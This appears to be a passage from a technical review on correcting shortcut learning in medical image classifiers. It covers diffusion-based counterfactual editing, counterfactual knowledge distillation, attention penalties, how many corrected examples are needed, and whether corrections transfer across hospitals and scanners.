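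Part of the explanation is that many copies kept the link between rulers and melanoma. According to a separate ruler-detection network, the repainting added a ruler to only 39% of the benign images and removed one from only 47% of the malignant ones. The diffusion model had learned from images in which every melanoma had a ruler, so it may have picked up the same shortcut.

Each real image helps much more than an edited one. On Waterbirds, adding 2,500 repainted pictures helped about as much as adding 100 real ones from the target groups, and Jin and colleagues advise collecting real images wherever possible. A hospital that already has 100 suitable target images might do as well by asking a doctor to diagnose them as by making thousands of edited ones.

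### Removing a device from an X-ray

A pacemaker or chest drain lies on top of the anatomy, so an editor has to remove it and leave everything else alone. The method of Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, called FastDiME, does this with the help of a second classifier that has learned to detect the device. The program adds a moderate amount of noise to the X-ray and then removes it step by step. At each step, it also nudges the image in the direction that lowers

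λ_c L_c + λ_1 L_1 + λ_p L_p

L_c is low when the second classifier finds no device. L_1 measures how much the pixels differ from the original, and L_p does the same for more general visual features. The three λ values set how much each term counts.

The second classifier needs a fairly clean image to work on, and halfway through the process the image is still noisy. An earlier method, DiME, ran the whole clean-up to the end at every step just to consult the classifier. FastDiME estimates the clean image in one calculation,

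x̄ = (x − √(1 − a) ε) / √a

where x is the noisy image, ε is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. This makes it up to 20 times faster. After a few steps, the program also compares x̄ with the original and allows changes only where the two already differ, which should confine the edit to the device.

FastDiME needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of X-ray and enough shortcut labels to train the second classifier, but no target images. Weng and colleagues designed it to measure how much a finished classifier depends on a device, but a developer could also add the edited copies to the training set.

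Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MedDiME*, made the process about four times faster again by editing a compressed version of the image. They report that earlier methods, including FastDiME, tend to change the background as well. They tested pacemakers only by removing them from images, because current diffusion models struggle to draw realistic ones.

In the worked example, erasing the marker from copies of the 475 marked diseased images would leave the unmarked images roughly balanced, at 500 diseased and 475 healthy. But 475 of the 500 marked images (95%) would still be diseased, so the marker would still predict disease. The developer also has to add markers to healthy images, or else erase them from every image and accept the weakness that Nauta and colleagues found. Metal tokens are easy to add to an image, unlike pacemakers.

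### What a generator may erase or add

A generator fills a gap with whatever was common in its training images. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) uses this to remove lesions. Its diffusion model was trained only on healthy mammograms, so it fills the area around a lesion with healthy tissue. A model that removes a chest drain could accidentally erase the edge of a collapsed lung beneath it in the same way. The edited copy would still be labelled "diseased" with the evidence gone, so the classifier would have to learn to predict the label from something else in the image.

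Generators can also add disease, and Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, built an editor that adds a named disease to a chest X-ray. They wanted to stop classifiers from using other diseases as a shortcut, since classifiers tended to raise their scores for every condition when any one was present. A radiologist and a trainee judged 800 edited images and found 93% realistic, though this figure may be too high because they saw no real X-rays for comparison. For most conditions, 35% to 50% of the images also showed an enlarged heart that had not been requested.

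Training on these copies alongside real images raised the AUC by 3% to 19% in internal tests, and by 1% to 11% for five of six conditions in external tests. It also produced a reverse shortcut, in which the retrained classifier tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. Each copy had only one added disease, so Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several to the same image.

### Letting the classifier's mistakes choose the edits

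The methods described so far require someone to know the shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which doesn't require this because it uses the classifier to find out what to edit.

Suppose every diseased training image has a marker and no healthy one does. The program uses a diffusion model to find a small, realistic change to a diseased image that makes the classifier answer "healthy". If the classifier relies on the marker, erasing it is enough. A teacher, ideally a doctor, then compares the edited copy with the original to check whether the sign of disease is gone. It is still there, so the copy joins the training set as a diseased image without a marker. Similarly, the program adds a marker to a healthy image, the teacher sees that the patient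 is still healthy, and the copy joins the training set as a healthy image with a marker.

The developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged set and repeats the process. Since the marker is now less useful to the classifier, the next round of edits should change the disease more often. Bender and colleagues write that the method also adds copies that the teacher agrees show the new diagnosis, with the new label, but their pseudocode adds only the copies that the teacher rejects.

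The method can work with empty minority groups because the classifier's reliance on the marker produces the missing images. If every copy changed only the marker, one pass over 500 marked diseased images and 500 unmarked healthy ones would give four groups of 500, but the teacher would have to judge 1,000 copies. Bender and colleagues confirmed that the method works with empty minority groups, but only on artificial squares and on celebrity photographs with an added copyright tag.

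The result depends heavily on the generator. On slides from Camelyon17, where each hospital's scanner and stain can act as a shortcut, the uncorrected classifier averaged 55.3% over the four groups. The method raised this to 78.7% with the team's own generator, SCE, but brought no improvement with three others, including FastDiME. Some generators tend to change only a few pixels, and some fail to change the classifier's answer at all. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that it can also be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier, the generator's own biases or an artefact of the search.

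The teacher's answers matter just as much. When Bender and colleagues replaced them with random ones, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Most of their experiments used an "oracle", a network trained on data without the shortcut. An oracle makes the experiments repeatable, but a developer who had one could use it as the classifier. The human teacher in the study judged only the artificial squares, where the right answer is obvious. A radiologist deciding whether a faint shadow has survived an edit will make more mistakes, and each mistake adds a wrongly labelled image.

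### Feedback accuracy

The developer also has to decide when to stop. Accuracy on a validation set from the same source is a poor guide, because it rewards the shortcut. Bender and colleagues instead use feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals from the validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of diagnosis:

feedback accuracy = accepted counterfactuals / all counterfactuals judged

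The marker reader from the worked example has a validation accuracy of 95%, but its feedback accuracy would be about zero, because every copy would differ only in the marker. If the generator and teacher were perfect, a classifier that relies only on the disease would have a feedback accuracy close to 100%.

Most classifiers use both features, which makes their scores harder to interpret. The score measures which feature the generator changed, not how much the classifier relies on each. A generator that favours small changes might alter a small nodule and leave the contrast alone, so a classifier that also depended on contrast could get a high score. The score can also be too low, for example if the generator cannot draw convincing disease.

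### Penalising attention to the wrong region

A mask can correct a classifier without any new images. One approach, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = L_CE + λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, Aᵢ is 1 if the mask marks that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is the probability of diagnosis k. The derivative measures how much a small change in the pixel would affect the classifier's answer, so training pushes the classifier to ignore the marked pixels. RR-ClArC applies the same idea to a direction in embedding space instead of a region of the image.

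Drawing the masks takes time, so *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, by Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, produces them with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. For each image, a program computes a heatmap of the areas that raised the classifier's score and divides it into seven regions. The vision-language model receives the image, the regions and a short expert description of the diagnosis. The regions it labels irrelevant become the mask.

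They tested the method on knee X-rays to which they had added the letter "L" or "R" as a hospital tag. The tag appeared on 50% of the healthy knees in the training set and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. To save effort, they requested masks only for the 256 training images on which the classifier was most confident, since shortcuts tend to make a classifier confident. Of these images, 56% had a tag, compared with 25% of a random sample.

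With GPT-4o as the judge, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points over seven training runs (standard deviation 6). With the newer GPT-5, it rose by 20 points (standard deviation 9). Average accuracy across the groups did not fall. The standard deviations measure variation between training runs and exclude the uncertainty from having only 100 test images per group.

The judge sometimes marked the wrong regions as irrelevant. Of the regions GPT-4o marked, 87% contained part of a tag, compared with 42% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Worst-group accuracy still rose by 9 points with GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because many of its errors fell on empty background, where a penalty does little harm. A mistake that covered the joint would be more serious, because training would then push the classifier to ignore the arthritis.

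Eye-tracking records show where a radiologist looked while reading an image, so they can serve a similar purpose to hand-drawn masks. GazeGNN, a chest X-ray network from 2024, builds these records into the classifier. Eye tracking requires no drawing, but radiologists also look at drains and markers, so a gaze record separates disease from shortcut less clearly than a mask does.

Moving a classifier's attention also doesn't prove that it has stopped using a shortcut. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained DenseNet-121 to produce heatmaps that a second network could not distinguish from lung outlines. The share of the heatmap outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%, and the F1 score rose from 0.898 to 0.926. But they did not compare groups with and without a shortcut. They also made altered copies of some X-rays before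 dividing the images into training and test sets, so versions of the same X-ray may have ended up in both. In some of the remaining errors, the classifier had concentrated on too small a part of the lung.

### Why masks cannot isolate a diffuse shortcut

A mask assigns each pixel to either the disease or the shortcut, but a diffuse shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness, affects the same pixels as the disease. Masking everything outside the lungs leaves the difference in sharpness inside them, and masking the lungs removes the disease. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that relevant and irrelevant features can't always be separated by location.

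Jin and colleagues' results on chest X-rays fit this. They trained a classifier on images from one American collection and tested it on another, which differed in contrast and other ways. The AUC on the second collection was 0.490 with ordinary training, 0.459 when they blanked out everything except the protected region, and 0.546 when they repainted the backgrounds. Even the best of these is close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Differences between the patients in the two collections may also have lowered the scores.

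Whole-image edits are better suited to the problem. A developer who suspects that contrast is a shortcut can vary it at random in copies of images from both diagnoses, so that it no longer predicts either. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation can in principle correct a diffuse shortcut that nobody has identified, because the teacher only has to judge whether the disease has changed and doesn't have to locate the shortcut. The gain on the Camelyon17 slides supports this, although an oracle supplied the judgements. A pathologist would find some of them difficult, because a seemingly harmless change in sharpness may also have blurred the fine detail that the diagnosis depends on.

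## How few corrected examples are enough?

The studies that vary the number of corrected examples do not agree on a minimum. In one study, 50 labelled images more than doubled a network's worst-group accuracy with one method, while 100 images made the same network worse with another method. Published counts also often leave out the labelled images that researchers used for tuning.

### From 25 to 200 labels per group

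Ahsan and colleagues tested correction with shortcut labels for 25, 50, 100 or 200 images per group, using skin images in which coloured patches were the shortcut. They compared their method, which silences units in a sparse autoencoder, with Deep Feature Reweighting, which refits the last layer, and with subsampling. The table gives accuracy in per cent on malignant lesions with a patch, the group they report as the worst. Without correction, ResNet-50 scored 33.5% and AlexNet 38.6%.

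| Network and method | 25 per group | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Deep Feature Reweighting | 20.6 | 30.3 | 58.4 | 73.0 |
| ResNet-50, subsampling | 27.7 | 38.4 | 61.6 | 58.1 |
| ResNet-50, silenced units | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| AlexNet, Deep Feature Reweighting | 47.0 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 66.1 |
| AlexNet, subsampling | 45.2 | 53.1 | 59.7 | 66.5 |
| AlexNet, silenced units | 52.8 | 54.1 | 56.5 | 58.9 |

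With 25 labels per group, refitting ResNet-50's last layer lowered accuracy in the worst group by 13 points and average accuracy over the four groups from 71.6% to 65.1%. With 50 labels per group, the refit still performed slightly worse than the uncorrected network, and it needed 200 to perform nearly as well as silencing. Overfitting is the likely cause, but the number of weights can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet's embedding is twice as long as ResNet-50's and the same refit helped AlexNet even with the fewest labels.

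The row for silenced units is flat because the method uses the labels only to rank the autoencoder's units by how closely they follow the patch, not to fit weights. If a few units respond clearly to patches, 100 images are enough to find them, and another 700 pick out the same units. For the same reason, more labels can't raise the method's maximum accuracy. In AlexNet, silencing reached only 58.9%, presumably because the units separate patch from lesion less cleanly.

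The other two methods overtook silencing on AlexNet at 100 labels per group, but only by two or three of the 100 test images, so the exact crossing point is uncertain. On Waterbirds, silencing did worse than Deep Feature Reweighting on AlexNet's worst group at every label count, with 41.2% against 58.4% at 25 labels per group. With ResNet-50, silencing was ahead at 25 labels per group (83.3% against 78.4%) and level at 200. So the claim by Ahsan and colleagues that their method performs best when labels are scarce holds for ResNet-50 but not in general.

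The smallest set in the study had 50 images, 25 of benign lesions with a patch and 25 of benign lesions without one. Silencing with those labels alone brought ResNet-50 to 74.3%, almost the same as with all four groups.

The published spread understates how much such results depend on luck. The 20.6% result has a standard deviation of 0.1 over three runs. Testing once on 100 images gives a whole-number percentage, and three whole numbers can't average 20.6 with so small a spread. Each run's figure must therefore be an average of several results, perhaps from different random draws of the 25 images. A hospital has only one set of images, so its result could be well above or below the average.

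### Eight minority images

Bender and colleagues tested methods with even fewer minority images, as did Delzer and Bender six months later. Both studies used 1,000 tissue images from two Camelyon17 hospitals whose stains differ in colour, chosen so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. Each minority group had ten images, eight for training and two for validation. Delzer and Bender added a second version with only one minority group, also of ten images.

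The starting model was a ResNet-18 without pretraining. In the version with two minority groups, it classified every training image correctly but got only 9.2% right in the worst group of a balanced test set. That test set had 6,800 images, far more than a hospital in this position would have.

Both studies also used 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which eggs mature, from rats in chemical safety tests. The classifier has to tell resting follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so it can use size as a shortcut. The link between size and growth arose naturally and is weaker than the shortcut link in the Camelyon17 images. The smallest group has 117 images, 93 of them for training.

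The table gives Delzer and Bender's results when every method that needs shortcut labels had correct ones. Each cell shows the average accuracy over the four groups, then the worst-group accuracy, in per cent. P-ClArC projects out the concept direction, RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to it, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation adds edited copies that a teacher has judged.

| Method | Camelyon17, two minority groups | Camelyon17, one minority group | Follicles |
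|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 / 9.2 | 75.4 / 42.1 | 72.5 / 48.1 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 63.2 / 23.0 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.7 / 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 72.6 / 53.9 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 66.7 |
| P-ClArC | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 76.6 / 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3 / 68.7 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 79.8 / 66.7 |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 78.7 / 45.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender call Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation the most consistent method. It had the highest average on six of their nine datasets, but five of those six consist of artificial squares or celebrity photographs. Its results on the three sets of tissue images were mixed. It had the best average on the follicles and the second best on the first Camelyon17 version, but its worst-group accuracy there was lower than that of Group DRO and both ClArC methods. On the second version it left the average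 unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy by six points, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. Group DRO and P-ClArC never had the highest average, but they raised both the average and worst-group accuracy on all three sets of tissue images.

Deep Feature Reweighting gained little on the first Camelyon17 version because its balanced set held only 32 images, eight per group, and the network had usually memorised the set during its first training. The refit therefore barely changed the weights. It worked much better on the follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the uncorrected network classified 81.6% of them correctly.

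Delzer and Bender took the balanced set from the training images so that every method had the same data, and they acknowledge that a held-out set would probably have helped. But with ten minority images in each group, holding any out would leave fewer for training the network. The lack of pretraining may also have hurt the refit, as it did when Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from scratch.

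The worst-group figures for the follicles all match whole numbers out of 24 or 27, so one image changes a figure by about four percentage points. Deep Feature Reweighting's lead over the four methods tied at 66.7% could be due to a single follicle.

The two studies do not independently confirm each other. Delzer and Bender co-wrote both, and the later study's averages for Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation on the follicles and the first Camelyon17 version are identical to those Bender and colleagues reported earlier. The average for Deep Feature Reweighting fell from 71.9% to 63.2% on Camelyon17 and rose from 73.3% to 82.7% on the follicles. The figure for the uncorrected follicle classifier also rose, from 65.9% to 72.5%.

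Neither paper explains these changes, which are as large as most of the differences between methods. On the follicles, they reduce Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation's lead over Deep Feature Reweighting from 10.6 points to 1.2. Delzer and Bender trained only one uncorrected network per dataset, so their results do not show how much a second run would differ.

### Four thousand judgements

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation needs no shortcut labels, while the methods it was compared with had perfect ones, as Bender and colleagues point out. But it needs a great many judgements. In the 2026 study, the program made four counterfactual images for each training and validation image, or about 4,000 for a set of 1,000. At ten seconds each, a pathologist would spend 11 hours on a single round. Labelling the original 1,000 images by hospital stain would take a quarter as many decisions, and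 each would be easier.

The teacher that made these judgements was again an oracle, not a pathologist. For Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender trained it on a version of the data with four equal groups, which a hospital that needs the correction doesn't have. The 78.7% and 83.9% therefore show what the method can do with a teacher that has already learned the task from clean data. A human teacher's score on the same images is unknown.

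Some of the gain appears to come from choosing and judging the edits, since adding more images made no difference by itself. Bender and colleagues also tried DiffAug, which uses the same diffusion model to vary training images without regard to the classifier's mistakes. It left the averages unchanged at 55.3% on Camelyon17 and 65.9% on the follicles.

A better starting network can replace many corrected examples. Bender and colleagues repeated the Camelyon17 test with UNI, a large network already trained on tissue images. The next table gives average accuracy over the four groups.

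| Starting network | Uncorrected | Deep Feature Reweighting | Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no pretraining | 55.3 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| UNI, all layers trained further | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| UNI, only a new last layer | 70.6 | 73.6 | 75.2 |

A frozen UNI with a new last layer and no correction averaged 70.6%, close to what Deep Feature Reweighting achieved on ResNet-18. Correction added at most 4.6 points. Training UNI's other layers on the skewed images lowered all three results, probably because it let the network adapt to the stains. Oddly, the smallest network has the best score in the table, and without repeated runs it is hard to say whether that result is reliable. Still, a hospital can download a pretrained network more easily than it can find minority patients, so it is sensible to try one first.

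### When clustering has to supply the shortcut labels

Delzer and Bender reran every method that needs shortcut labels with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heatmaps of the classifier's decisions. The clustering worked almost perfectly on artificial squares, where the shortcut was background brightness, but often failed on more complicated images.

In the first Camelyon17 version, the clustering produced usable labels only for the cancerous tissue, where eight of the 11 images it assigned to the minority group belonged there. For the healthy tissue, it picked out a few images from one hospital that were partly covered by a black bar, instead of the ten images with the unusual stain. On celebrity photographs where the opacity of a watermark was the shortcut, the minority group had ten images. The clustering assigned 30 images to that group, and only six of them belonged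 there.

Ten images may be too few, and too different from one another, to form a cluster. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels. Delzer and Bender had to plot the images in two dimensions, try different layers of the network and draw the clusters by hand. They also knew the correct answer while they searched, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could get the same results.

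On the second Camelyon17 version, Deep Feature Reweighting, Group DRO and P-ClArC raised the average by 5.6 to 6.4 points with correct labels, but by only 1.1 to 2.1 points with inferred labels. With inferred labels, Group DRO and P-ClArC also had lower worst-group accuracy than the uncorrected network. On the follicles, switching from correct to inferred labels lowered RR-ClArC from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is also worse than no correction. P-ClArC rose from 76.6% to 78.3%, but worse labels should not improve a correction, so the rise is better explained by chance in the choice of settings.

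SpurCon avoids clustering by starting from ten hand-labelled images per group, and Nadir and colleagues found that performance changed little when they labelled more. Its inferred labels were about as good on Waterbirds (AUC 0.954) as on CheXpert. In the Camelyon17 set, ten per group would be every minority image. Someone would have to go through nearly all 1,000 images to find them, which would label the whole collection and leave nothing to infer. In a set this small, inferring labels makes sense mainly when nobody knows what the shortcut is, which is also when clusters are hardest to check.

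### The labels held back for tuning

All these methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the layer to correct, and developers normally choose them by accuracy on a validation set. Measuring accuracy in each group requires shortcut labels in that set too. *NeuronTune* (2025) notes that methods that avoid group labels during training still need some in a held-out set to perform at their best.

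Ahsan and colleagues had a balanced validation set of 800 labelled images, 200 per group. They computed the correlations on images from this set, so the 25 per group may be among those 800. Either way, the label counts in their table do not include any contribution from the remaining images. They argue that their method needs no validation set to choose how many units to silence, because accuracy on Waterbirds stayed level over a wide range. But they needed group labels to discover that, and the autoencoder has other settings to choose.

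A hospital would also struggle to assemble such a set, because malignant lesions with a patch are rare. Most of the 300 such images in the validation and test sets presumably had the patch pasted in.

The same issue affects a recent result on Waterbirds. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.8% for a method that uses about 60 reference images, 1% of the data, to weight the training images. The method takes these reference images from a group-labelled validation set, which it also uses to select the final model. It can also work without group labels if the validation images are representative of the test images, but a hospital can't count on this if its validation images come from the same source as its training images.

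Delzer and Bender study the case where the validation set is as short of minority images as the training set. With two images in a minority group, one lucky guess raises that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5. Validation scores were consistently too high, and for more complicated shortcuts they often led to the wrong choice of settings. On the follicles, where the minority groups were larger, the validation scores favored a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test images. A version that differed only in how it estimated the concept direction would have scored 81.1%, moving the method from last to third among the five corrections.

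RR-ClArC was affected most because it has the most settings to tune. Its penalty strength alone ranged from 0.1 to 10 million, and small changes in the settings could alter the result drastically. On the celebrity photographs with a watermark, the version chosen with inferred labels averaged 57.0%, compared with 68.7% for the version chosen with correct labels. One of the other top 20 candidates would have done about as well as the version chosen with correct labels, so the correction had worked but a worse version was selected. Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO have fewer settings, so there are fewer chances of selecting a version that classified the two validation images correctly by luck.

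Artificial images might replace examples that a hospital can't collect. *SAGE* (2026) generates a balanced set for Deep Feature Reweighting instead of collecting one. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.7% with a collected set and at most 88.6% with a generated one. On CelebA, the generated set reached up to 82.6%, against 62.8% for the collected set. But Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 88.3% on CelebA with a collected set, so the comparison depends heavily on how each set was built. These results on CelebA's celebrity photographs also don't show that a generator can produce images of the rare patients a hospital lacks.

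### The smallest amounts tested

The following table lists the smallest amount of correction these studies tried with each method on medical images. The Camelyon17 rows refer to the version with two minority groups. Only rows with the same images and starting network can be compared.

| Method | Correction needed | Smallest amount tested | Worst-group accuracy before and after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
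| Deep Feature Reweighting | Shortcut labels for a balanced set | 8 per group, Camelyon17 | 9.2 → 23.0 |
| Subsampling | Shortcut labels for a balanced set | 25 per group, skin | ResNet-50: 33.5 → 27.7; AlexNet: 38.6 → 45.2 |
| Group DRO | Shortcut labels for all training images | 800 images, 8 in each minority group, Camelyon17 | 9.2 → 53.9 |
| P-ClArC | Shortcut labels within one diagnosis | 400 images, 8 in the minority group, Camelyon17 | 9.2 → 62.6 |
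| RR-ClArC | Shortcut labels within one diagnosis | 400 images, 8 in the minority group, Camelyon17 | 9.2 → 68.7 |
| Silenced autoencoder units | Shortcut labels within one diagnosis | 25 in each of two groups, skin | ResNet-50: 33.5 → 74.3; AlexNet: 38.6 → 51.6 |
| SpurCon | Shortcut labels for a few images in every group | 10 per group, chest X-rays | 35.6 → 73.0 |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Judgements on counterfactual images | About 4,000 judgements by an oracle, Camelyon17 | 9.2 → 45.9 |

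The amounts exclude images used only for tuning. For Group DRO and the two ClArC methods, those were 200 more images with shortcut labels.

The number of examples needed depends on the shortcut, so the table does not give a minimum for any method. Delzer and Bender gave RR-ClArC a single minority group of ten images in two other datasets. Average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 92.4% where the shortcut was the brightness of a background, but only from 76.2% to 78.6% where it was a person's sex in photographs classified by hair colour. Ten images can show a network what a bright background looks like, but they can't represent all the ways in which men and women differ in photographs. By that reasoning, correcting for a metal marker should take fewer examples than correcting for the look of a scanner, although none of these studies compared the two.

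The choice of network matters as much. ResNet-50 and AlexNet gave different results with the same skin images and labels, and a developer can't tell in advance which of the two their own network will resemble.

Tuning uses some of the available images, so a hospital with 25 images in a minority group has fewer than 25 for the correction itself unless it chooses every setting beforehand. Choosing settings in advance is feasible for a method with one or two of them, but risky for RR-ClArC, whose best settings did not carry over even between two versions of the same dataset.

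## Does a correction hold at another hospital or on another scanner?

A correction often fails to carry over to another hospital. It targets one known shortcut in one hospital's images, and the next hospital has different scanners and patients, and a different share of people with the disease. The classifier may also have switched to a second shortcut that tests at the first hospital did not reveal.

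### When a second shortcut replaces the first

Suppose the hospital in the worked example has two scanners. One scans 90% of diseased patients and the other scans 90% of healthy patients, whether or not their images have a marker. The developer corrects the classifier with images balanced for the marker. In those images the scanner still matches the diagnosis 90% of the time, so the classifier can stop using the marker and rely on the scanner instead.

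Its accuracy would then be 90% in all four groups, matching the classifier that recognised only the disease. Worst-group accuracy would have risen from 0% to 90% even though it had learned nothing about the disease. At a hospital with a single scanner, this classifier would do no better than guessing.

Something similar can happen with real images. Müller and Berens cite work by DeGrave and colleagues on a COVID-19 X-ray collection in which almost all the positive images came from one source. Networks trained on it relied on side markers, annotations and patterns at the image borders. A network that loses one of these cues can shift to another.

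*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) corrected for two shortcuts at once. In one experiment, it detected fluid around the lung in CheXpert images, with the patient's sex and age as the shortcuts. Each shortcut matched the diagnosis in about 90% of the 4,126 training images. The method divides the embedding into one part for the disease and one for each shortcut, and trains each part to predict its own label. It also penalises the mutual information between the disease part and the shortcut parts, which is zero when neither gives any information about the other.

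An older version, MIMM, handles only one shortcut, so Fay and colleagues trained it once for sex and once for age and averaged the two results for the disease. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Same links as in training | Links reversed | No links |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.6 | 42.6 | 64.0 |
| MIMM, one shortcut at a time | 87.2 | 51.0 | 71.4 |
| Rebalancing for both shortcuts | 77.7 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
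| MIMM-X, both shortcuts | 86.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

Correcting one shortcut raised accuracy on the reversed images by 8 points, and correcting both raised it by 28. The second correction may not account for all of that difference, because MIMM-X also adjusts how much each prediction task counts during training. In a similar experiment on brain scans, MIMM-X scored 82.8% on reversed images with this adjustment and at most 54.0% without it.

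Rebalancing, which shows the model under-represented images more often, did about as well as MIMM-X on the X-rays. On brain scans without any links, it did better (87.3% against 82.6%), though it more than tripled the size of the training set. Both methods require someone to name and label every shortcut in advance.

Each additional shortcut also doubles the number of groups. If 5% of the 500 diseased patients in the worked example were exceptions to the marker shortcut and, independently, 5% were exceptions to the scanner shortcut, only about one patient would be an exception to both, which is too few for a balanced set.

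### Different patients and different disease rates

Even a classifier without shortcuts can look worse at a new hospital if the disease is rarer there. Collapsed lungs appear in 28.4% of images in SIIM, a public X-ray collection, but in 0.3% of those in PadChest. If a classifier detects 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 90% of other patients, 78% of its alarms would be correct on SIIM, but less than 3% would be on PadChest. A developer who saw only the false alarms might conclude that the correction had failed.

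Other differences between hospitals change the error rates. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that specificity fell by up to 24% in external tests, although sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of them.

The largest test of whether corrections transfer used a patient's age, race and sex as the possible shortcuts. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding. Some networks had ordinary training, and others used resampling, Group DRO, adversarial training or an averaging method meant to improve performance on new data. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the shortcut label from the first network's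 embeddings, while the first learns to produce embeddings that make those predictions fail.

Yang and colleagues compared the share of cases of each disease that the network missed in different patient groups. For "no finding", they compared how often it called a sick patient healthy. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points. For an enlarged heart, the gap between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40 was 20 points. Group DRO and adversarial training closed that gap on Boston images, with a similar AUC.

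They then tested the networks on five other public collections, from Stanford, Bethesda (two), Alicante and Hanoi. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, they checked whether networks with a small gap in Boston also had a small gap elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five combinations, meaning that networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. It was weakly positive (below 0.5) for three more and stronger for the remaining eight, reaching 0.98 for age and fluid around the lung.

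A smaller gap in Boston was a reasonable guide to the gap elsewhere in only about half the combinations. The AUC was much more predictable, since networks with a high AUC in Boston consistently had a high one elsewhere. A good external AUC therefore doesn't show that the correction has held. The same team's 2023 workshop paper, *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift*, had already reported that the reduction in gaps often did not transfer.

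A gap between groups can open at a new site because the change of site affects one group more than another. One network trained on Stanford images to recognise X-rays with no finding treated men and women almost equally there. On Boston images, it wrongly called sick women healthy 3.9 percentage points more often than at Stanford, but sick men only 0.8 points more often, a difference the developer could not have predicted from the Stanford results.

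Yang and colleagues also tested ways to choose a network when only Boston images are available. Across 42 combinations of external collection, diagnosis and attribute, they got smaller external gaps, on average, by choosing the network whose embedding contained the least information about the patient's age, race or sex than by choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training, which removes this information, gave the smallest external gaps of the methods tested.

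The published p-values for these comparisons, which are as low as about 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate how certain the finding is, though its direction is more trustworthy. They come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the same 42 results, so more resamplings would make them even smaller without adding any data.

Removing such information also has drawbacks. For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps between groups in missed illness had larger gaps in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies. Unlike a metal marker, age or sex can be a real cause of disease, so removing all trace of it may not be desirable.

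### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

In pathology, the way a laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue leaves a diffuse signature on every slide. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from more than 140 institutions, each code for a slide's source stands for one institution and one type of cancer (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, 2026). A network that recognises the source from its signature can therefore infer the type of cancer.

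Most recent pathology classifiers start from a foundation model such as UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images. *HERO* (2026) notes that if the foundation model's embeddings contain the hospital's signature, every classifier built on them inherits it.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured the signature in ten such models. They took 2,000 small squares of tissue from five hospitals and five cancer types, and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each square in embedding space. Their robustness index is

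R = Σᵢ Bᵢ / Σᵢ Hᵢ

where Bᵢ is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type as square i, and Hᵢ is the number from the same hospital. An index above 1 means that cancer type shapes the embeddings more than the hospital does. Only one model, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with 1.2. Another, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74, and a linear classifier could identify the hospital from its embeddings with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

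The signature also influenced diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues classified each square by its nearest neighbours and examined the mistakes on breast and colon cancer, for which all five hospitals had supplied images. If the hospital had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours responsible for a mistake would come from the same hospital as the square. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same hospital.

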